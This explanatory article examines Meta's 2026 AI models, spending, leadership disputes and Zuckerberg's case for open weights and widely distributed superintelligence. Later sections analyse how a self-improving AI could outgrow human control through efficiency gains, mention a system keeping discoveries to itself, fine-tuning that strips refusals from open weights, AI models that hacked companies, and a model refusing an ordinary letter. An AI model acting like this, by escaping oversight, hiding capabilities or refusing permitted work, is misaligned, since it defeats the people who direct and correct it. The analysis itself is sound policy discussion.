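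The model was good at understanding images. Wang acknowledged that it was behind its rivals in programming, and several employees said that staff who tried it for coding still preferred Anthropic's Claude. Outsiders found Meta's model hard to judge because the company ran it mainly inside its own products and gave few other companies access. Meta released an update, Muse Spark 1.1, in July (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*).

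Meta had more success with the public. On 8 September 2026 it launched Muse in the United States, an app with a personal agent that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Wang uses it to find rare teas from farms in Taiwan and Japan. Muse became the most popular free app in Apple's store and had more than 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower that Witman cites. Zuckerberg has since said that more than 10 million people have used it. These are good figures for a new app, but Meta can advertise to billions of people, and its Meta AI assistant already had more than a billion monthly users in June 2025 because it was built into WhatsApp and Instagram. Continued use will be a better measure of Muse's success.

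Muse Wonder followed on 12 October, along with a stronger version called Muse Wonder Full. Meta called Muse Wonder frontier-class, the first time it had used the term for one of the laboratory's models. Zuckerberg had promised fifteen months earlier to reach the frontier "in the next year or so", so Meta was close to on time if its description is accepted.

Independent test results are less favorable. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines tests of reasoning, specialist knowledge, programming and multi-step work as an agent into a single score, the Intelligence Index. In November 2026 Muse Wonder scored 44, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was about a month newer, scored 65. The comparison did not include Meta's best model, Muse Wonder Full, which developers could not get through Meta's programming interface, so that model may be closer to the top than these scores suggest.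 The index also depends on which tests go into it, and it doesn't measure some abilities that matter a great deal to Meta, such as understanding a photograph taken through smart glasses. Even so, 21 points is a wide gap, and Muse Wonder is at the frontier only if the term is defined loosely.

### What Meta is spending

Meta's capital spending, which goes largely to data centres and their chips, rose from $28 billion in 2023 to $72.2 billion in 2025. The company expects to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. That is about three-quarters of a year's advertising revenue at the mid-2025 rate of $46.6 billion a quarter, though advertising revenue has grown since.

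Zuckerberg recalled on the podcast that in late 2025 he had talked with Wang about writing a cheque for "$100 billion or $200 billion" and had asked him whether he was sure it would work. At a meeting of executives in Hawaii, Susan Li, the chief financial officer, took Wang aside several times to tell him that the model had to be good and that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

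Li's warning is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that everything depends on one model. Meta can use the same computers to choose posts and target advertisements, which is how it makes nearly all its money, and it expects the Muse models to improve both. Goldman argued in August 2025 that the talk of superintelligence was best understood as an extension of this business. Mike Proulx, an analyst at Forrester, disagreed and told her that Meta was trying to build "the best and most powerful AI models, period". The size of the 2026 budget supports Proulx's view, since a company that only wanted better advertising could have spent far less or rented a model from another company.

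### Two views of Wang's record

Wang's supporters say he took over a demoralised organisation and released a competitive model within a year. Russ Salakhutdinov, a Carnegie Mellon professor and former vice president of AI research at Meta, told the *Financial Times* that TBD Lab had done an impressive amount in a short time. "Alex knows what he doesn't know and he's willing to listen," he said. Meta said Wang's record "speaks for itself".

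The critics who spoke to the newspaper called Wang's leadership frenetic and thought he had oversold modest progress. One former employee said that Wang and Zuckerberg had "set a pretty low bar" for Muse Spark and that the other laboratories were moving fast. Wang wanted to put the models first, which caused friction with some other executives who worried more about getting products out. Morale outside his laboratory was poor amid repeated layoffs to offset the cost of AI. Employees also protested against a plan to record their computer use as training data, and Meta withdrew parts of it.

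LeCun's criticism is more specific. He said that Wang learns fast and "knows what he doesn't know", almost the same words Salakhutdinov used to praise Wang. But he also said that Wang has "no experience with research or how you practice research", and so doesn't know what would attract researchers or put them off (Ngo, 2026, *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'*). LeCun had just lost an argument about the company's direction, so he wasn't a neutral judge.

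The results since then do not quite bear him out. Wang has attracted researchers well enough, with very large sums of money, and they have delivered a series of models roughly on schedule, but they have not caught up with Meta's competitors. LeCun's complaint might explain that, if a more experienced head of research would have made better technical bets. But Meta started well behind, and eighteen months is a short time to overtake companies that had worked on little else for years and kept improving. It is still disappointing that Meta remains far from the lead on the one public comparison available, after spending more than almost anyone to catch up faster.

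### The board's power over releases

In August 2026, Meta gave its board of directors the power to approve the criteria for releasing AI models and to review releases. Until then, Zuckerberg and the executives under him had made these decisions.

The change puts a check on Wang. To release a model that fails the criteria, he now needs open approval from directors, who have legal duties to the company and all its shareholders. Written criteria also leave a record that a court or regulator could later ask to see. Knowing this may make executives more careful when they are racing to match a competitor's launch.

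It does much less to restrain Zuckerberg. Shareholders elect the directors, and he controls most of the votes, so a director who blocked a release he wanted could lose the seat at the next annual meeting. In the June 2025 memo he counted this control among Meta's advantages, writing that the company's structure let it move "with vastly greater conviction and boldness" than others. The directors could still embarrass him by resigning in protest or putting their objections on record.

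The board's power over releases also doesn't cover how large a model Meta trains or how it uses models it keeps to itself. Release is the right point to intervene if the main danger is that people will misuse a model after downloading it. But Wang himself has warned of systems that their own developers cannot control, and that risk begins earlier, during training and internal use, when the board has no formal say.

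## Zuckerberg's case for open weights and personal superintelligence

Since 2024, Zuckerberg has argued that powerful AI is most dangerous when only one company or government has it, which would make spreading it widely a safety measure. He used to prefer doing this through open weights, which means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. He calls this open source, although Meta usually doesn't release the training data. He has made his case in two interviews, two letters and a long essay. Throughout them he has remained worried about concentrated power, but he has become much less willing to give away Meta's best models.

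### What he said from 2024 to 2025

In April 2024 Zuckerberg told Patel that he was "very pro open source" but had not committed to releasing everything. He said Meta would not release a model that became capable of something qualitatively new if doing so seemed irresponsible. When Patel asked what sort of change would qualify, Zuckerberg found it hard to answer in the abstract, but said the test was whether Meta could mitigate a harmful behaviour once it appeared. Patel wished that Meta would write down in advance which results would stop a release, as other laboratories had. Zuckerberg thought that was fair for existential risk, but he didn't want to neglect everyday harms such as fraud.

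Patel also asked whether Meta would give away a model that had cost $10 billion to develop, if it was completely safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said. He cited as a precedent the Open Compute Project, in which Meta published the designs of its servers and data centres. Manufacturers standardised on those designs, prices fell, and Meta saved billions. He reckoned that if outsiders worked out how to run Meta's models 10% more cheaply, the saving on a budget of $100 billion might by itself justify releasing the models. He also resented Apple's power to block features in Meta's phone apps and didn't want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. But Meta had never published the code for Instagram, and he admitted that releasing the model would be a harder decision if it became "more of the product itself".

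Zuckerberg set out his case for open weights in a July 2024 letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", released with the largest Llama 3 model. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook the proprietary versions of Unix, and wrote that Meta could release its models openly because its business did not depend on selling access to them. He also argued that closing American models would mostly keep them from start-ups and universities, not from China, because the models fit on a thumb drive and spies could steal them.

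By April 2025 Zuckerberg was defending Llama against doubts about how open it was. Its licence required any company with more than 700 million users to reach an agreement with Meta before using it, and developers had to put "built with Llama" on their applications. Zuckerberg told Patel that the limit was meant for giants such as Microsoft and Amazon, which would otherwise resell Meta's work without paying for it. Patel asked why Meta should bother publishing its models now that other companies were publishing good ones. Zuckerberg suspected that some of them did so only to compete with Meta and would stop if Meta stopped. He said Google's Android had become steadily more closed because it had no open rival.

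Zuckerberg's newer argument was about values. French users of an early Llama had complained that it sounded like an American who had learned French. He concluded that a model reflects its makers' outlook, and he worried that code written by a model from a hostile country might also contain planted weaknesses.

On 30 July 2025, a month after announcing Meta Superintelligence Labs, Zuckerberg signed Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that other companies wanted to automate all valuable work and leave people living "on a dole of its output", while Meta would give each person an AI agent to direct towards their own goals. He promised to share the benefits as broadly as possible, but added that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took this as a sign that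 Meta might be preparing to scale back. The caveat was at least a year old, but Zuckerberg now thought superintelligence was "in sight" and had seen Meta's systems begin to improve themselves, so a model too dangerous to release was no longer a remote possibility.

### The balance of power

The fullest version of the argument is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words that Zuckerberg signed on 10 August 2026. It goes roughly like this:

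1. People's values conflict, and no technology can satisfy opposing values at once. A single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values, so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
2. People and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check, as long as none of them is far stronger than the rest.
3. Superintelligence should therefore go to everyone.
4. Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals it is meant to pursue, should mean making each agent serve its user's goals, within legal and safety limits.

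Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court with a bad case. If everyone had one, he says, trials would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford better counsel. Likewise, he argues that one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had them, people would use them to repair their own systems. As an example of the kind of alignment he dislikes, he cites another company's model that refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents, on the ground that standardised testing was unethical.

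The first step is a good argument against giving control of the world to one machine, or to the company that trained it. It does little to address safety researchers' more common worry that engineers may fail to make a system pursue anyone's goals. Zuckerberg answers that people won't trust an agent with their private affairs if it works against them. He concludes that once billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, alignment to individuals' interests will "by definition" have been solved.

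That doesn't follow, because people can rely for years on something that behaves well in ordinary use and badly in a rare situation nobody has tried. Heavy use also doesn't show that a product serves its users' goals. In 2025 Patel doubted that TikTok users would say they were happy with the time they spend on it. Zuckerberg thought then that people are smart and know what is valuable in their lives, which is often true but is a weak basis for declaring a technical problem solved.

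The lawyer example has a different weakness. Meta plans to offer a free version of its agent and auction extra computing power. If more computing power makes a better lawyer, the richer litigant will still have the better lawyer. Zuckerberg could fairly reply that a free superintelligent lawyer would be a huge improvement for people who now have none, but that wouldn't necessarily make the two sides evenly matched.

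Checks also need to be independent. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, who agrees with Zuckerberg that open models are important but objects that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if those systems were fully open. Widespread use of one model also poses a safety risk, because a billion agents running on the same weights could all share the same flaw and would then be little use as checks on one another. Zuckerberg partly allows for this when he writes that the balance would be better with several laboratories whose models have different values.

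### When the attacker has the advantage

Developers make a model refuse dangerous requests mainly by fine-tuning it, a further round of training that adjusts the weights. Patel's best objection in 2024 was that once the weights are released, anyone who has them can fine-tune the model again and remove the refusals. "That's true," Zuckerberg said. He expected most people to use the standard version and a few to remove the protections in bad faith. He then turned to the danger of one institution having much stronger AI than everyone else. That may be the larger risk, but the risk Patel raised remains.

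The objection still applies to Meta's newest open model. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because of the particular risks of open weights, and found strong safeguards in its tests. The same announcement invites developers to fine-tune the model. Meta now has the kind of written framework Patel asked for, and it reported that the model met the thresholds for release. But the most important test of an open model is how it behaves after a determined person has tried to undo its safety training.

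Zuckerberg's general answer is that defenders will have better AI than attackers. In 2024 he compared a very intelligent AI to a hacker who travels back in time a year or two, knowing every security hole discovered since. Open software helps against such an attacker because one fix can spread quickly to banks, hospitals and governments. In 2026 he added that the AI company Hugging Face had recently relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident. He also proposed that labs give the government partly trained versions of new models, so that engineers can secure critical systems before the public gets the finished ones. This proposal is sensible, but it concedes that giving everyone the same tool isn't enough, because defenders need it first.

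Biological weapons are a harder case for Zuckerberg's argument. Patel described a model that could look at a failed smallpox culture and explain what to change, and asked what would happen if defence didn't have the advantage there. Zuckerberg answered, "I don't know that everything in the world is like that." He suggested leaving some knowledge out of a model's training and agreed that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if nobody had AI able to counter the threat.

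By 2026 he had a longer reply, arguing that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done much damage with them, perhaps because cybercrime is more profitable. He wants governments to control dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and to approve new treatments faster. If harmful examples begin to emerge, he says, "then we should adjust our strategy".

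Controlling materials is good advice whatever Meta releases. The historical record is less reassuring than he suggests, because it comes from a time when few people had the necessary skill, and giving everyone a scientific assistant would change that. Defence is also much slower in biology than in computing. A company can send out a software patch overnight, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured before anyone can receive it. Waiting for examples suits a model that runs on Meta's own computers, because Meta can change it or switch it off, but Meta can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

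### Self-improvement in numbers

In both interviews Zuckerberg doubted that AI would escape human control by rapidly improving itself. He told Patel in 2025 that power plants and data centres take years to build. He also said that Meta's advertising team already had more good ideas than it could test, even with three and a half billion users, because each trial needs hundreds of thousands or millions of people to give a reliable result.

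The 2026 essay takes the possibility much more seriously. Zuckerberg writes that a self-improving system might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. It could then overtake everyone else combined while running on only "a fraction of the world's compute". Better software gets more from existing data centres, so the time it takes to build new ones is less of an obstacle. (The advertising team's problem remains, because the system would still need computing power to test its ideas.)

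Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and the system holds 2 of them. After a hundredfold gain it commands

2 × 100 = 200 units, against 98 for everyone else.

More generally, a system with a share s of the world's computing power and an efficiency gain of g is ahead of all others combined when

s > 1 / (1 + g).

For a hundredfold gain, the threshold is just under 1%.

Zuckerberg proposes that Meta, other frontier laboratories and cloud companies build enough computing power to stay competitive in self-improvement while leaving the "significant majority" of it under people's direction. By his own figures, a majority isn't nearly enough, because if laboratories gave 10% of the world's computing power to self-improving systems and kept 90% for people, the systems would have 1,000 units and people would have 90.

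The remedy can work if the improvement spreads. If the other 98 units in the first example get the same software, they become equivalent to 9,800, against the system's 200. A laboratory would want to share the improvement because its customers would pay for it, and Zuckerberg notes that rivals copy innovations within months. But he also calls a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", and a system with its own goals might have reason to keep its best discoveries to itself. So the outcome depends mostly on how fast others get the improvement, which a rule about dividing up computers doesn't determine.

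His other reply is that several laboratories may reach superintelligence at around the same time. If two systems each start with 2 units and make the same hundredfold gain, each ends with 200 and the rest of the world has 96. Neither system could overpower the other and the rest of the world together, but people would direct less than a fifth of the total and would have to hope that the two systems remained rivals. The two gains must also be close in size. If the second system had made only a tenfold gain, it would have 20 units, and the first system's 200 would exceed the remaining 116. Zuckerberg himself writes that there may be no way to expect benevolence from superintelligence that people don't direct.

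He nevertheless says that a self-improving AI is "by definition" advancing its own goals, and that this isn't inherently harmful while the balance of power holds. The definition seems wrong, because a laboratory could give a system a narrow task, such as making computation cheaper, and have people check each change before using it. That would be slower and put the laboratory at a competitive disadvantage, but it would address the danger more directly than a larger data centre would.

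Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rejects this approach entirely. In the report by Chan and Ortutay, he asked what makes Meta think anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He pointed out that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. This is evidence that developers can lose control of today's much weaker systems, though it doesn't show that control is impossible. Aguirre wants governments to pause advanced AI development, whereas Zuckerberg fears that even a month's delay could let foreign laboratories get ahead.

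### What Meta has released

| Model | Release | How Meta offers it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 to Llama 4 | July 2023 to April 2025 | Open weights, with licence conditions |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed, at first mainly in Meta's own products |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open; small enough for a personal computer |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Closed; through Meta's programming interface and Muse Code |
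| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | Closed; only for Muse Code subscribers |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Open weights, with limited commercial terms |

After Llama 4, Meta published no open successor for sixteen months. In August 2026, Zuckerberg explained the gap by saying that Meta Superintelligence Labs was now "up and running" and would "resume releasing some open source models soon". Muse Glimmer came out the same day. He had feared that others would close their models if Meta stopped publishing its own. They evidently didn't during the pause, because he now called the open ecosystem strong. However, he complained that foreign laboratories had several advantages in it, and blamed American restrictions on training data.

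Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2 with its weights published, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) indicates. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes, so Meta recommends running it on two of Apple's Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. That is expensive for a home, but a small company or university department could afford it. The licence lets "many developers" use the model for free, so some will have to pay.

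Meta had announced stronger models three days earlier. Developers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's API or its coding product, Muse Code, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*. Keverenge (2026) noted in *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* that Wonder Full is limited to Muse Code subscribers. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary, and that Wang cited security and performance as reasons.

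This is roughly what one would expect from Zuckerberg's two reservations of 2024. The first is security, but the second is probably at least as important because the model is now the product. People use the Muse agent directly, and subscribers pay for the better version.

Meta lets customers use both Wonder models, so it hasn't taken what the essay calls the most dangerous course, in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves. But customers are renting the models and don't have the weights, so Meta can raise the price, forbid a use or withdraw a model. That is close to the power over other people's work that Zuckerberg resented Apple having.

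### Wang's warning

On 22 November 2026, Wang published an essay on X called "Superintelligence is Arriving". A mathematician at Anthropic had just used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. According to Lichtenberg, Wang wrote that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research, and that the remaining obstacles were specialist know-how, "plumbing, and experimentation".

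Wang shares Zuckerberg's aim. He wants a future in which "all humans have greater agency and empowerment" and rejects any "handover" of society to AI (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he urged the industry to look beyond safety and security and build technology that empowers people.

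Wang is much less confident that people can stay in charge. He finds it hard to imagine humanity controlling "fully unconstrained" self-improvement, or a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. Distributing superintelligence widely wouldn't address the second worry, since each person would have an agent they couldn't supervise. Three months earlier, Zuckerberg had written that he was surprised so much talk of AI was "filled with doom". He also assumed superintelligence was coming within a few years and asked who would have it. Wang calls it "lazy thinking" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to build it safely.

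After a hostile reaction, Wang defended Meta's record. He said that Meta had delayed the launch of Muse for months, and that Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories to put the vast majority of their computing power towards serving people. Zuckerberg did call for something close to that, but he also wrote that any laboratory that doesn't give a self-improving system substantial computing power will "inherently fall behind", and that Meta must give it enough to remain competitive. On that reasoning, Meta's rivals largely decide how much computing power it devotes to self-improvement, which leaves little room for the choice Wang was asking the industry's leaders to make.
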